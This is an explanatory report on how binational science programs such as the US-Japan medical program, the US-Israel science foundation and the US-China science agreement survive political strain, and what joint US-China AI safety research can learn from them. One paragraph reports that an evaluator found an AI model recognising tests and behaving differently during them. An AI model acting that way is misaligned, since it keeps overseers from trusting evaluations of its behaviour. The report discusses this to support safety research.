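# What keeps binational science programs going through political strain, and what joint AI safety research can learn from them

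## What binational research programs are and what counts as surviving

In a binational research program, two governments set up, fund and oversee research together under a standing arrangement. The arrangement usually includes a signed agreement, a committee with members from both countries, a way of choosing topics, and a source of money that outlasts any single project. The United States and Japan have run such a program in medicine since 1965. The United States and Israel have run another since 1972, through a foundation that gives grants across most of the sciences. Other programs began with comparable backing from presidents and ministers but ended after about a decade.

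Most long-lasting binational research programs eventually face political strain, meaning a dispute, sanction, war or change of government that gives one side a reason to stop cooperating. How some of them survive it has become a practical question for artificial intelligence, because the United States and China are the two leading AI powers and an accident with one country's systems could harm the other. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as ABC News (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Whether they could also sustain a joint research program is an open question. Much of the evidence comes from older programs in medicine, energy, space and nuclear security.

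### How they differ from other scientific cooperation

Most research across borders needs no government program. Two scientists can meet at a conference and write a paper together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers co-author more papers than researchers from any other pair of countries, and that China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017. Official contact on AI lagged far behind. AI first became a topic at a US-China summit in 2023, and the two governments held one dedicated dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024.

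Co-authorship can thrive without governments, but nobody is responsible for keeping it going. In CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy describe a fall in joint US-China papers since 2018, when the US Justice Department launched its China Initiative and the wider relationship soured. The two governments still extended their science agreement that year.

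The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement, which Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in January 1979, is an umbrella agreement. An agreement of this type permits cooperation between two governments and sets its general terms, but usually provides no funding. This one lists the kinds of activity the two sides may undertake, such as exchanges of scientists and joint projects, and creates a joint commission to plan them. The Congressional Research Service (2024) estimates in *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* that the research itself happens under 30 agency-level protocols and 40 sub-agreements. The United States has 60 umbrella agreements for science and technology, with more than 2,000 sub-agreements.

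GAO's *Federal Research* (1999), an audit for the US Congress, covered 575 international science agreements that were active at seven agencies in fiscal year 1997. More than 90% had led to research projects or related activity. Among agreements between agencies, the share ranged from 61% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to 98% at NASA. These figures are old, and the auditors defined activity generously, counting consultations among scientists. When an agreement led to nothing, officials often blamed a change in one country's priorities or a lack of funding.

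Multinational laboratories also differ from binational programs, which either partner can end by withdrawing. CERN, the particle physics center near Geneva, has its own site, staff and budget, and more than twenty member states pay into it, so it would continue if one left.

In foreign aid, one government funds institutions in another country. Binational programs can resemble aid. The US-Japan medical program, for example, began partly to strengthen Japanese research capacity, according to AMED, Japan's agency for medical research. But Japan pays for its own scientists and appoints its own half of the joint committee, so the program is fully binational.

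### Allied, rival and unequal pairs

The United States and Japan are an allied pair. The United States and the Soviet Union were a rival pair that competed for security and aimed missiles at each other even as they signed several science agreements in 1972. The United States and Israel are an unequal pair because their resources differ enormously, but they are also allied. A pair's labels can change over time.

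The US-China pair has done that. In 1979 the United States wanted closer ties with China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and China lagged behind most developed countries in science. Among the countries that report to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, China ranked seventh in research spending in 1991 and second by 2021. An agreement that had suited two very unequal countries with a common adversary came to serve two rivals of much more similar strength. Supporters and critics of the agreement both told the Congressional Research Service that the version in force until 2024 did not reflect this change.

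### Three measures of survival

Whether a program has survived depends on whether one means that the agreement is still in force, that the governments are still paying for research, or that scientists from both countries are still working together. Any of these can continue after another has stopped.

The legal measure is the easiest to apply and probably the least informative. The US-China agreement lapsed on August 27, 2024, and on December 13 the State Department announced that the two sides had signed a five-year extension. By this measure, cooperation stopped for three and a half months and then resumed. The gap probably changed little in the laboratories, because joint work between the governments had already shrunk dramatically during the Covid-19 pandemic.

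Funding takes more care to measure, because many programs use parallel funding, in which each government pays only its own scientists. GAO's *Federal Research* (2022) found that three of the five American agencies it reviewed had committed $28.9 million directly to Chinese entities from fiscal year 2015 through 2021. The Department of Energy made no direct awards to Chinese entities, yet for much of that time it was a partner in the US-China Clean Energy Research Center, which involved more than 1,000 people from American universities, national laboratories and companies. A count of direct payments to China would leave out the center, so the useful figure is what each government spends on the joint work, at home or abroad.

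Steady payments can also hide a slow decline. The US-Israel foundation pays for grants with the interest from an endowment, a fund set aside in advance. The two governments last added to it in 1984, despite high inflation since, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S.-Israel Binational Foundations*. The foundation still makes grants, and Bar-Ilan University's *Binational Science Foundation (BSF)* lists a maximum of $250,000 for a regular project lasting two to four years.

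Joint science is the hardest of these to measure. In the US-Japan program, a standing joint panel of scientists plans the research in each field. *U.S.-Japan Cooperative Medical Science Program*, by the American infectious disease institute NIAID, describes panels with five members from each country. The panels write research guidelines, each country supports its own work, and the scientists present and discuss their results at annual meetings. By a strict standard, this might count as two national programs with a shared conference. The program moved closer to joint research in 2016, when it began giving collaborative awards, and AMED opened the ninth round of these in 2025.

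Observers can disagree about whether the same joint work succeeded. CSIS credits US-China cooperation on influenza surveillance with improving the seasonal flu vaccine. The Congressional Research Service reports critics' complaint that China has reportedly withheld influenza strains needed for American vaccines. Both accounts may well be true, but of different years. Better evidence of joint science would be shared samples or data, experiments that both sides designed, and papers from the program with authors from both countries.

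A program can survive by legal measures long after its research has stopped. In an invented example, two neighboring countries sign a ten-year agreement on earthquake research in 2010, with automatic renewal unless one side objects. For five years their seismologists pool readings from sensors on both sides of the border. Then a territorial dispute breaks out. One ministry stops granting visas and the other cancels its grants, but neither objects to renewal in 2020, because an objection would need a minister's signature and would make the news. In 2026 the agreement is still in force, the joint committee meets by video every spring, and two secretaries draw salaries, but nobody has exchanged a sensor reading for a decade.

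Such cases are common among international bodies. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) sorted international economic organizations since 1950 by whether they met regularly and made progress toward their goals. About 52% were alive and functioning, and 10% were essentially dead. Gray calls the other 38%, nearly, zombies, which keep operating but achieve little of what their founders intended. The sample is mostly regional trade bodies with permanent staff, so the percentages may not carry over to research programs. They do suggest that a list of agreements in force would greatly overstate how much cooperation is going on.

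The US-China umbrella agreement is now close to this condition. It is in force, but CSIS described government-to-government cooperation under it as "highly constrained" after the extension. *Science in the crosshairs* (Peng, 2026) reported in July that scientific collaboration between the countries was at a historic low. The US Congress was discussing a ban on using federal research funds to collaborate with certain Chinese entities.

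A dormant agreement can still be worth keeping. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, argues that continued meetings can preserve legal authority, institutional memory and working contacts, which lets an organization adapt when politics change. Whether an agreement is still legally in force is therefore worth recording separately, but it is a poor basis for calling a program a success. Governments set up these programs to get research done, so joint science should count most in judging them.

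### The programs compared

Looking only at programs that survived is misleading, because a feature they all share, such as a governing board with equal numbers from each side, may have been just as common among programs that ended. Failure is also common. *Death of international organizations* reports that more than a third of the intergovernmental organizations created since 1815 no longer exist.

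| Partners | Field | Years | Worst strain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Japan (allied) | Medicine | 1965– | Trade disputes of the 1980s | Active |
| US and Israel (allied, unequal) | Most sciences | 1972– | Repeated wars in the region | Active |
| US and Soviet Union (rival) | General science and technology | 1972–1982 | Afghanistan, 1979; Poland, 1981 | Lapsed |
| US and Soviet Union (rival) | Medicine and public health | 1972–1991 | Afghanistan, 1979; Poland, 1981 | Continued at a lower level |
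| US and Soviet Union (rival) | Nuclear fusion | 1973–1991 | Afghanistan, 1979; Poland, 1981 | Continued; led toward the ITER reactor |
| US and China (unequal, later rival) | Umbrella agreement | 1979– | Strategic rivalry; lapse in 2024 | In force, little joint science |
| US and China (rival) | Clean energy | 2009–about 2020 | Trade and technology disputes from 2018 | Ended |
| US and Russia (unequal, later rival) | Security of nuclear materials, through weapons laboratories | 1992–about 2014 | Annexation of Crimea, 2014 | Ended |
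| US, Russia and others (unequal) | Civilian work for former weapons scientists (ISTC) | 1992– | Russia's withdrawal, 2015 | Active without Russia |
| US, Russia and others (rival) | International Space Station | 1998– | Invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Active |

The last two have more than two members, but they belong in the comparison because each began as a bargain centered on the American-Russian relationship.

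### Technical AI safety research and why rivals might share it

Technical AI safety research is scientific work on making AI systems behave as intended and on testing, understanding and verifying them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) divides the field into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for failures and misuse. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

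One problem is that some AI models can recognize a test and behave differently during it. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found so many signs of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. Researchers are therefore trying to build tests with fewer cues that reveal them as tests. Others work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They are trying to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons so thoroughly that retraining cannot easily restore it. Research on verification aims to let a country prove how much computing power it used to train a system without revealing the system.

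Two competing governments might share such work because the harm crosses borders. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and an attacker on another continent can use them. Bengio and colleagues add that a few notorious incidents anywhere could put people everywhere off the technology. They draw a comparison with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. The comparison fits governments slightly less well, since neither aircraft maker fears an attack by the other.

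Bucknall and colleagues offer a closer precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries were safer if neither set off a war by accident. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

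AI safety research often lacks that second advantage because it can also make a partner's AI systems more powerful or easier to deploy, a problem known as capability spillover. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It makes models safer but also improves their performance. Some safety work also involves secrets from outside AI. For example, a test of whether a model could help build a chemical weapon draws on expert knowledge of such weapons. Bengio and colleagues write that sharing much of what researchers learn often serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". That seems right for a method of checking how much computing power a training run used, but much less so for a technique that makes a rival's model more capable.

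## Agreements, renewals and joint committees

Governments usually build a joint research program in layers. Leaders announce that they want to cooperate, diplomats sign an umbrella agreement, agencies sign protocols under it, a joint committee plans the work, and scientists carry out the projects. Political strain rarely affects every layer at once. The US and China have kept the upper layers of their science agreement but do less research under it. In the US-Japan medical program, much busier committees have kept research going for sixty years, but those two countries are allies.

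### From a leaders' statement to a project

A leaders' statement mainly gives officials permission to work with the other side, because an official who proposes a meeting can point to the president's wishes. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the outcomes of Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States. They include an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November 2026, and a communication channel for AI incidents. But the statement provides no money, and the list includes no joint research on AI or anything else and omits the science agreement.

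The order can also be partly reversed. In July 1978, before the United States and China had diplomatic relations, Jimmy Carter sent his science adviser, Frank Press, to Beijing with the heads of NASA, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. *From Collaboration to Controversy* (DeMarco, 2024) recounts that officials were negotiating the first agency agreements by that fall. Chinese leaders wanted diplomatic relations first, probably to win concessions on Taiwan. The agencies had the work ready when the leaders' decision allowed it to start.

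The umbrella agreement followed in January 1979. Its text, which the USC US-China Institute reproduces as *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange, Jan. 31, 1979*, has eleven short articles that name seven fields, from agriculture to space, and leave room for others. Each government promises its "best efforts" to let the other's scientists and equipment in and out. All activities are "subject to the availability of funds", so neither side owes the other any research. They are also subject to each country's laws, so the agreement cannot override an export control or a refused visa. DeMarco points out that American export rules changed repeatedly over the decades, which changed what the two countries could share, while the agreement itself stayed the same.

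The text is vague partly because of how the two sides wrote it. China sent a draft on January 1, 1979, closely modeled on its recent agreements with France and West Germany, and the Americans replied two days later. The Chinese negotiators resisted American language on intellectual property, correctly saying that it had no basis in Chinese law at the time. They also questioned the American guidelines on who should pay for exchanges. The final text leaves both matters to later accords between agencies. DeMarco concludes that the room for real negotiation was, and still is, in those accords.

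An agency protocol names the two bodies responsible for a field. NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, has one protocol with China's meteorological administration on atmospheric science and another with its oceanic administration on marine science and fisheries. The agencies can fund the work from their own budgets, which the diplomats who negotiate umbrella agreements usually cannot do. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American departments of agriculture, energy and health have the most agreements of this kind. A protocol does not protect an agency from budget cuts or ensure that it stays interested in the work.

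A protocol's wording determines whether it stays in force after the umbrella agreement ends. Under Article 11 of the 1979 agreement, ending the agreement does not affect the "validity or duration" of the accords made under it. But some protocols run only as long as the umbrella agreement does, and the two governments have had to extend these each time they extended the agreement.

The agreement also set up a Joint Commission on Scientific and Technological Cooperation, with a co-chair and members from each country. The commission plans and coordinates the work and can create working groups. It is supposed to meet once a year, but the Congressional Research Service reports that the heads of the White House science office and China's science ministry lead a full meeting about every two years, and a smaller secretariat meets in between. The agreement gives the commission no budget and no power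 to make an agency fund anything. The commission has no staff of its own, because a science office in each government does the coordinating alongside its other duties. The board of the US-Israel foundation has much more power because it controls a fund.

The research happens only in projects. CSIS credits one project, a decades-long study, with helping to prevent millions of birth defects. Scientists can often keep such a project going when the commission misses a meeting, as long as their own agencies still pay them and let them travel. A well-run commission is little use if the agencies have stopped funding projects.

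### Renewals since 2016

The U.S.-China science and technology agreement runs for five years at a time, and both governments have to agree to extend it. Renewal was routine for a long time, but every renewal since 2011 has been late. In April 2006 the two sides signed a five-year extension at a White House ceremony, according to the State Department's *United States and the People's Republic of China Renew Science and Technology* (2006). They signed the next one in 2011, according to the White House's *U.S., China Extend Science and Technology Agreement*.

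| Expiry date | What the governments did | Time without an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| April 25, 2016 | Extended it for one year by exchange of letters | None |
| October 26, 2017 | Signed a six-month extension on January 30 and 31, 2018 | About three months |
| August 26, 2018 | Signed a five-year renewal on September 17 and 22, 2018 | Just under four weeks |
| August 27, 2023 | Signed a six-month extension on August 31, 2023 | A few days |
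| February 27, 2024 | Extended it for six months by exchange of notes | None |
| August 27, 2024 | Signed a five-year renewal on December 13, 2024 | Three and a half months |

The first delays came from talks over a new American annex on intellectual property. NOAA's library record of the agreement shows that officials expected to finish by April 2017, but the talks took almost a year and a half longer. The State Department's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018), the official text of the January 2018 extension, states that the agreement had "terminated" the previous October. A second State Department text, also titled *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018), states that it terminated again in August 2018. This text also shows that the 2018 renewal was signed in September, not in June as the Congressional Research Service reports. The June date may belong to another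 short extension.

The dates for 2023 and 2024 come from the library records for *Scientific and technical cooperation* (2023) and the State Department's *Scientific and technical cooperation agreement* (2024), and from Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024). The lapse of August 2024 got most of the attention, but it was only twelve days longer than the one in 2017–18. The agreement lapsed at least four times in seven years. After each of the longer gaps, the governments backdated the new protocol to the day the old one ran out, so on paper cooperation never stopped. This suggests that neither government saw a lapse as the end of the relationship.

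### What changed in December 2024

The renewed agreement is much narrower. CSIS identifies three main changes, all of which the United States asked for. Cooperation now covers only work between the two governments in the hard sciences, whereas earlier versions also encouraged work between universities and in the social sciences. A new annex on data calls for transparency and reciprocity. The agreement also adds protections for visiting scientists.

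Only some of those protections are new. CSIS quotes a promise to help people and equipment cross the border promptly, but the same sentence was in Article 7 in 1979. The new part is a rule that neither side should arbitrarily detain or threaten participating scientists, or bar them from leaving the country. American scholars doing fieldwork in China had become worried about such treatment.

The most important change for AI is in what the agreement covers. According to the State Department, cited in ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*, the agreement covers only basic research and excludes the development of sensitive new technologies, including AI and quantum computing. The South China Morning Post reported that the department also strengthened the review American agencies carry out before they start or continue a joint activity. Given how the department has described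 the agreement, an official would have good reason to reject a proposal to test a model for dangerous behavior, even though one could argue that such testing is different from developing AI.

The limit to government work would be a second obstacle, because much of the research on making AI models safe happens in companies and universities, which the agreement no longer covers. In *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (China IPR, 2025), Mark Cohen, a specialist in Chinese intellectual property law, criticizes this change because private partners are often more exposed than governments when relations are bad. He calls the new text "a narrow and weak bridge", though still better than no framework. DeMarco is more positive about a narrow agreement, because science was one of the few politically safe subjects in 1979 for two governments that barely knew each other, and an agreement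 that avoids sensitive topics might make it one again. Both may be right, but DeMarco's argument does not help AI safety, which is now one of the sensitive topics.

### The critics and the defenders

DeMarco found that American politicians worried about the agreement from the beginning, but in the early decades they did not propose letting it end. But on June 27, 2023, two months before the agreement was due to expire, House Republicans urged the State Department not to renew it, arguing that Beijing would use it to help its military (Malay Mail, 2023).

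Critics complain that China takes more than it gives. In 2019 China cut off access to coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that the United States had helped to fund. In 2017 American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents from projects under the agreement that China had commercialized with no commercial benefit to the United States. The first example is fairly damning, since access to data and institutions is one of the few things the agreement explicitly promises. The patent count is harder to judge without knowing how many American patents came out of the same projects, or what the Chinese ones were worth.

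Critics also say that the US government does not know what it has agreed to. In an April letter, the House Oversight Committee (2026) complained that agencies could sign sub-agreements with China without telling the State Department. The department replied in May that it has a way to track them, but each agency decides which ones to report. In June the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked GAO, the audit office of Congress, to find out how many sub-agreements American agencies have with China, going back to 1979, and what they cover.

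This second complaint is the critics' strongest, because the State Department has more or less confirmed it. It supports keeping a proper register but does not show that the research itself does harm. Congress is also partly responsible, because in 2016 it repealed a requirement for reports every two years on how the agreement benefited China's economy and military. That requirement came from a law passed for fiscal year 2003.

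Eight years later, the House voted to bring back something similar. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Science and Technology Agreement Enhanced Congressional Notification Act of 2024* (2024) would have required the State Department to send Congress the full text of any renewal at least 15 days before it took effect, with an assessment of the risks. It also called for annual reports on every joint project. The House passed the bill on September 9, 2024, two weeks after the agreement had lapsed, but it did not become law. The bill was less hostile than the letters and described scientific cooperation with China as potentially "a useful tool of United States foreign policy".

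The defenders mostly argue that an imperfect agreement is better than none. The Washington Times (2024) quoted Roger Pielke of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as saying that the agreement's existence matters much more than its exact terms. CSIS's *The Case for Renewing the U.S.-China S&T Cooperation Agreement* reported that officials in Beijing valued the agreement highly, as the first the two countries reached after establishing relations. CSIS later said that joint work lets Americans see what Chinese laboratories are doing, which matters more now that China is a scientific peer.

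In the South China Morning Post's *Clock ticks down for China-US science deal amid tech theft fears*, Richard Suttmeier, a political scientist who has studied the relationship for decades, agrees with critics that China gained the most from the agreement, largely because it started so far behind. But he says many of the biggest gains, such as places for Chinese students at American universities and transfers of American technology, came largely from outside the agreement. The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, describes the agreement as the framework that let Chinese students come. If Suttmeier is right, ending the agreement would have taken much less from China than the agreement's opponents hoped.

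Both camps probably overrate the agreement. The United States has let it lapse four times, and the sharpest falls in cooperation had other causes, such as the pandemic, criminal investigations of scientists and export controls. DeMarco similarly argues that rewriting the agreement will not remove the risks, because it was never their source. An umbrella agreement makes joint research easier mainly for agencies that already want it.

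### Where the agreement stands in 2026

The current term runs to August 2029. *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), published in May 2026 by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, surveyed the surviving contacts and named public health, environmental science and disaster prevention as fields that remain open. But most of its examples were student exchanges, teaching seminars, academic forums and track two dialogues, which are regular talks between experts who do not speak for their governments. It mentioned no meeting of the joint commission, and a state broadcaster arguing that cooperation was continuing would surely have mentioned one if it had taken place.

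American policy has meanwhile made the lower layers harder to use. CSIS noted that the National Institutes of Health has barred the researchers it funds from passing any of that money to foreign collaborators. In July 2026 the Pentagon updated its list of foreign institutions it accuses of problematic activities. The list now has 130 entries, 88 of them Chinese, including Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026). China's commerce ministry protested that Washington was politicizing research.

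*Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen, 2026), published a week before that protest, describes a paper in which two Fudan researchers argue that scientific ties can still steady the relationship if the governments stay in constant contact, clearly define the boundary between security and development, and cooperate in fewer fields. The 2024 agreement already limits cooperation to fewer fields, and the joint commission was responsible for keeping the governments in constant contact.

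The AI dialogue of September 2026 has a leaders' statement behind it, but the statement sets up no joint committee to plan research, and the existing umbrella agreement excludes AI. A US-China program in AI safety would therefore need a new agreement or an amendment to the existing one.

### What an expiry date does

The five-year limit has helped American negotiators a great deal. The agreement lapses unless both governments renew it, so either can hold out for changes. The United States did so in 2016–18, gaining the annex on intellectual property, and again in 2023–24, gaining the new rules on data and on the safety of scientists. China wanted to keep the agreement, so it had reason to accept these changes. If the agreement had been permanent, the United States could still have threatened to leave, but leaving is a more drastic step than declining to renew, and a less believable threat.

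The same date also helps opponents, who know when the decision will come and benefit from delay, because the agreement ends if it isn't renewed. The letters from Congress cluster around the deadlines. On December 12, 2024, one day before the renewal, Moolenaar, Barr and colleagues (2024) asked Secretary of State Antony Blinken to stop it. They wrote that a renewal so late in the president's term was an attempt to "tie the hands" of the next administration. Five Republican senators made much the same complaint (Office of Senator Young, 2024).

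Those complaints had some merit, and the governments could have avoided them. The original deadline, in August 2023, fell more than a year before the presidential election. Two short extensions and a lapse pushed the decision into the weeks between the election and the handover, a poor time to commit the next president to anything. Each short extension creates another deadline that opponents can use, sometimes at a worse moment. The 2029 deadline is better timed because it falls about seven months after the next inauguration.

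Removing the expiry date would not stop the attacks. The House Oversight Committee began its inquiry in April 2026, when the agreement had more than three years left to run, and targeted the sub-agreements, which can become controversial at any time. Automatic renewal also makes it easy to keep an agreement in force after the research has stopped. It might be better to give the agreement a long or open-ended term and review each research topic every few years. Opponents would then have to attack cholera research or earthquake research on its merits, and officials could drop a weak topic without putting the others at risk.

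### The US-Japan medical program

The US-Japan Cooperative Medical Sciences Program began with a joint communiqué on the health of the peoples of Asia, which President Lyndon Johnson and Prime Minister Eisaku Sato issued when they met in January 1965. They promised a greatly expanded joint effort in medical research, and the program started the same year. *Organization and History*, the program's own account, describes a review system with three levels of committee.

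A joint committee of prominent medical advisers sits at the top. The State Department appoints the American delegates and Japan's foreign ministry appoints the Japanese ones. The committee meets once a year to set policy and advise both governments on the program's scope and direction. A subcommittee below it meets twice a year, writes reviews and recommends which research areas to continue, add or drop, so the joint committee has a written assessment when it decides. The joint panels, each with five scientists from each country, form the bottom level and revise their research guidelines as the science advances.

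The joint committee has often used this power, which let the program take up new problems such as AIDS instead of keeping to its original list. The first five areas, in 1965, were cholera, leprosy, tuberculosis, parasitic diseases and viral diseases. The committee added malnutrition in 1966, environmental causes of mutations and cancer in 1972, hepatitis in 1979, immunology in 1981, AIDS in 1987 and acute respiratory infections in 1996. By then the leprosy and tuberculosis panels had merged, which made scientific sense because closely related bacteria cause the two diseases.

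The focus on Asia probably helped as well. The program covers a region from South Korea to Pakistan, and most of the patients it is meant to help live outside the two partner countries. That gave the United States and Japan little to compete over. It also gave the program a purpose that did not depend on relations between the two, and a reason to bring in others. The panels can include scientists from developing countries, and the program holds a yearly conference on new infectious diseases in various countries around the Pacific.

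The program moved to joint awards at its fiftieth anniversary, in January 2016, when the heads of AMED and the National Institutes of Health signed a memorandum of cooperation. AMED's *50th Anniversary Celebration of the U.S.-Japan Cooperative Medical Sciences Program* reports that the first joint call for proposals led to 13 funded projects. The program also created an award for female scientists and scientists early in their careers. The joint awards were still running in 2025.

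The program's paperwork has become lighter over time. In its early decades the program reported on its work every five years. The joint committee now plans a declaration of principles every five to ten years. It approved the latest one described by AMED, the Bethesda declaration, in February 2017, a year after the anniversary it was meant to mark. Members of Congress wrote letters when a US-China renewal came a year late, but the medical program's late declaration had no such consequences because the research did not depend on it.

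The United States and Japan were allies throughout, and the strain on the program was mild. The trade disputes of the 1980s were bitter, but the United States was also defending Japan, and neither government had a serious reason to stop its scientists from studying hepatitis. The program's survival is therefore weak evidence on whether joint panels would last between governments that see each other as a threat. It is better evidence on how to prevent slow decay, which is the more common problem for a program that faces no political opposition. Even governments that are not allies could easily copy the subcommittee's regular written reviews and the committee's power to change topics.

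### Permanent staff and how long organizations last

Two cases are too few to show how much the design of an agreement matters. Political scientists have studied the question statistically, but for organizations with several member states. *Death of international organizations*, by Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, covers 1815 to 2015 and finds that more than a third of these organizations have died, which counts against the old assumption that governments almost never close one.

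*Institutional Design for a Post-Liberal Order* (2021), by Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra, examines why some international organizations last longer than others. It covers 150 organizations between 1815 and 2014 and uses survival analysis, which compares how likely organizations with different features are to die at a given age, counting only those that have lasted that long. Of the features tested, only the size of the secretariat, or permanent staff, was significantly related to survival. Organizations with large staffs coped better with outside pressure. Flexibility clauses, which governments write into treaties so that an organization can adapt to shocks, made no detectable difference.

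The result on flexibility is a reason not to rely too heavily on clever renewal clauses. The result on staff makes sense because permanent employees know the rules, remember past crises, look for new tasks when old ones disappear, and have jobs to defend. But the cause may partly run the other way, since governments give more staff to organizations that they already value and would have kept anyway. Staff can also keep an organization going after it has stopped doing anything useful, as Gray's zombies show. A large secretariat is therefore better evidence that an organization still legally exists than that it still produces joint science.

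The findings apply only partly to two-country programs. An organization with twenty members can continue after losing one, and its staff can appeal to the other nineteen. A two-country program ends if either partner leaves, however good its staff. Most binational programs are also far too small to have a large secretariat. The practical equivalent is a few officials in each country whose main job is to run the program and who keep their posts when governments change.

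The US-Japan program has something close to this in the medical research agencies that run it on each side. The US-China agreement has always had less of it, and may now have even less. Cohen noted that press reports in April 2025 suggested the State Department would close the office responsible for its science agreements. A year later, Congress asked the department why it could not keep track of those agreements.

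## Where the money is held and who controls it

The joint commission under the US-China science agreement has no budget, so agencies in each country decide whether to fund what it plans. The US-Israel foundation has had its own capital since 1972. This difference affects who can stop the research, how quickly they can stop it, and what consequences they face.

Governments mainly pay for joint research through endowments, yearly appropriations or parallel funding. With yearly appropriations, a legislature approves money each year and a ministry or agency hands it out, sometimes directly to institutions in the partner country. Parallel funding, as in the US-Japan medical program, usually comes out of yearly budgets too, but no money crosses the border.

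| Way to pay | Who can stop it | How fast | Political cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment | The government that holds the capital, or either one by ending the agreement | At once for the holder; slowly for the other | High, because it means openly breaking up a shared institution |
| Yearly appropriations | The legislature, or the ministry that awards the grants | At the next budget, or within weeks if the ministry cancels grants | Usually low |
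| Parallel funding | Either government, for its own half | At the next budget or call for proposals | Lowest, because an agency can simply not issue a call |

### The US-Israel Binational Science Foundation

The United States and Israel signed the foundation's agreement in New York on September 27, 1972, and it took effect the same day, according to the U.S. State Department's *Binational science foundation, agreement between United States and Israel* (1972). Each government was to contribute $30 million. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *U.S., Israel to Sign $60m Science Pact* reported that Israel was sending its finance minister, Pinhas Sapir, to the ceremony. The American economy was more than a hundred times larger than Israel's, so equal shares were a much bigger sacrifice for Israel, but they also gave it a good claim to an equal say.

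The two governments last added to the U.S.-Israel Binational Science Foundation's endowment in 1984, bringing it to $100 million. Israel holds the money. In slides from about 2005, the foundation acknowledged that the Israeli government controlled the endowment and was in practice subsidizing the foundation. The endowment was yielding about $12 million a year, or 12%, while US government bonds paid between 4% and 5%. A safe investment on the open market would have earned less than $5 million, so the other $7 million or so was in effect an extra Israeli contribution. The Jewish Virtual Library later put the income at about $17 million a year, even further above what $100 million could safely earn.

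Israel had good reason to be generous, because its scientists received most of the grants. Until 1995 the foundation funded only the Israeli partner's research in each project and gave the American partner travel money. Americans then became eligible for research funds too, but around 2005 they still received only a quarter of the total. The partners in each project decide how to split their grant.

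Because Israel holds the capital, an American administration has no yearly payment to withhold and no easy way to stop the grants. It would have to end the agreement or get the board to stop making awards, and then negotiate for the return of its share. Israel could stop the grants much faster, since it controls both the capital and the subsidy, but it would mainly hurt its own scientists. The partner with the most to lose from stopping therefore holds the money, which may be the arrangement's most useful feature. Rivals would find this hard to reproduce, because few governments would willingly leave capital in a rival's bank after Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

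### How the foundation chooses what to fund

Each government appoints five members of the foundation's governing board, and the chair alternates between the countries every year. Around 2005, the American members were a State Department representative, two executives of the National Science Foundation (NSF), an executive of a scientific society and a university professor. The Israeli members were chief scientists from government ministries and representatives of the science academy and the finance ministry. Neither side can outvote the other, so a new policy needs support from both, but five members voting together could also block a budget.

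The board mainly decides on money and fields, so it has few chances to interfere with a single project. Heni Haring, the foundation's assistant director, described the process in a 2022 presentation. Every proposal needs at least one scientist from each country and gets three to five outside reviews. Panels of Israeli and American advisers then rank the proposals, partly on how strong the collaboration is. The board decides how far down the ranking to fund, so a politician who disliked a project would have to persuade the panel that it was bad science.

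About a quarter of proposals succeed. In the 2020–21 round for the physical and social sciences, 27% of 381 proposals succeeded, with rates ranging from 17% in sociology to 44% in mathematics. Competition was also stiff in 2005, when the foundation says it turned down a winner of that year's Nobel Prize in economics.

The foundation's running costs are low. In 2022 it spent about $1.2 million on administration and $20 million on research grants, and Haring put the usual overhead at 6% to 7%. (Bar-Ilan University's current guidance also lists 15% for indirect costs, but the scientists' own institutions take that separately out of each grant.) One small office in Israel handles the administration. This is close to the smallest permanent staff a binational program needs, and the endowment pays for it, so the foundation doesn't have to ask either government for that money each year.

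### What a sum fixed in 1984 buys now

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index averaged 103.9 in 1984 and 313.7 in 2024, so prices roughly tripled. The two governments would have had to raise the endowment from $100 million to about $302 million over that period to preserve its value.

The foundation calculated that its endowment's yearly income fell 28% between 1995 and 2005, from $13.3 million to $9.6 million in 1995 dollars. Since 2001–02 it has accepted proposals in each field only every other year, because it could no longer afford a full competition annually. It also considered raising money from American donors, which most of the board saw as the only way to keep the program effective.

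The three US-Israel foundations, which cover science, industry and agriculture, later commissioned a study from the Economic Strategy Institute that made the case for new capital. *A Certain Future for the U.S.-Israel Technology Partnership* puts the average grant from the science foundation at about $140,000, compared with roughly $500,000 from the NSF. Some Israeli scientists had given up their binational grants because European funders offered more and did not let them hold both. The study's estimates of economic benefits deserve some suspicion, since the foundations wanted it to persuade Washington to pay. Its account of shrinking grants is more believable because it matches what the science foundation was already reporting in 2005.

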